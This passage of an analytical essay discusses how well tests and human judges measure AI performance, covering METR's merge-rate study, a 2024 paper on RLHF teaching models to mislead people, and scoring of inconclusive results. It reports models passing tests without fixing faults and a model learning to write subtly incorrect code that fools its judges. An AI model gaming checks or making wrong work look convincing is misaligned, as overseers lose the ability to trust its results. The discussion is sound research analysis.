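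The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had originally been accepted. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate scored 50%. On this scale, the models' merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

The correction is uncertain, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. A merge rate of 34% would be corrected to 62% at the low end of that range and 42% at the high end. Even if the true acceptance rate were 55%, the average gap would still be about 16 points.

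Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written for one fix may reject other correct ones. In a small sample, METR found this problem in 1 of 27 tasks, so it probably explains little of the gap here.

The verdict on a rejected patch depends on why the maintainer rejected it. A patch that doesn't fix the fault, or that fixes it and breaks something else, passed the tests without achieving the outcome, so it is an exploit under the divergence test, though many such patches are probably honest mistakes. A patch that works but is badly written succeeds for someone who just wants the fault fixed and fails for the person who has to maintain the code. The verdict remains open for patches that one competent maintainer would merge and another would send back, and there are probably many of these, judging by the human patches.

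METR does not claim to have found a fixed limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which other models have since overtaken. Current agents might do much better in a new review if they could respond to comments. Following merged patches for a year or two would show whether the maintainers' judgements were right.

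### When people are the check

The maintainers were experts reading code in projects they knew. Developers of language models have often relied on less expert judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the measured proxy is human approval. People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes answers better or only more convincing. The researchers measured how accurately people judged a model's work before and after this training, using questions and programming tasks with known correct answers. Wrong answers became more convincing. On the programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the judges devised. These programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common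 errors that people look for. Earlier experiments had used rewards designed to be hacked, but this one used ordinary training methods.

A little arithmetic explains why approval cannot reveal the problem. Let $R$ mean that an answer is right, $W$ that it is wrong and $A$ that a judge approves it. Then

$$P(A) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R) + P(W)\,P(A \mid W).$$

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and judges approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 60%. Training could raise it to 70% by making two thirds of the answers right. It could also raise it to 70% by leaving the answers no better and getting the judges to approve half of the wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.)

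The researchers could separate these effects only because they had the correct answers. Nobody can run the same experiment directly on tasks where human judgement is the only check, and those are the tasks for which people most need to know the result.

The models in the 2024 experiment are now out of date, so its results don't give error rates for current systems. METR's later study is more encouraging about expert judges, who found faults that automated tests had missed. But they also rejected a third of the human patches, which shows that experts are also inconsistent. More reviewers would average out some of the inconsistency, but not a weakness they all share, such as a tendency to trust code that looks tidy.

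*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026), described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A real gap is plausible, because verifiable tasks provide excellent training when a program can score millions of attempts accurately and with little compute. Some of the apparent gap could come from measurement, since successes on open-ended tasks are harder to demonstrate.

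METR's figures provide a small test of whether such a gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than merge rates (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The data are compatible with a widening gap but too noisy to establish one.

### Inconclusive as a result

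"Not yet shown to be a success" may sound like a polite way of saying no, but it changes the numbers that people should report. The A-Lab's corrected results list 36 compounds made, 17 not made and 4 inconclusive. Its success rate $s$ at making its targets is therefore a range:

$$\frac{36}{57} \le s \le \frac{40}{57},$$

or 63% to 70%. This is narrow enough to be useful. For GNoME's stable crystals, the only part of the range with direct experimental support in the 2023 paper is the lower end, 736 out of 381,000, or 0.2%. The true share that chemists could make is probably far higher, but the paper's experimental matches alone cannot show how much higher.

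Automated scoring often has no category for undecided cases. A test suite returns pass or fail, and reinforcement learning needs a number for every attempt. If designers count undecided attempts as successes, a search can score well by producing work that is hard to check. Counting them as failures removes that advantage, but some real successes are lost. The AlphaEvolve team made a similar choice when it repaired its scoring of networks so that errors could only lower a candidate's score. However, a search scored this way will favour goals that people can check quickly, even when goals that take longer to check matter more.
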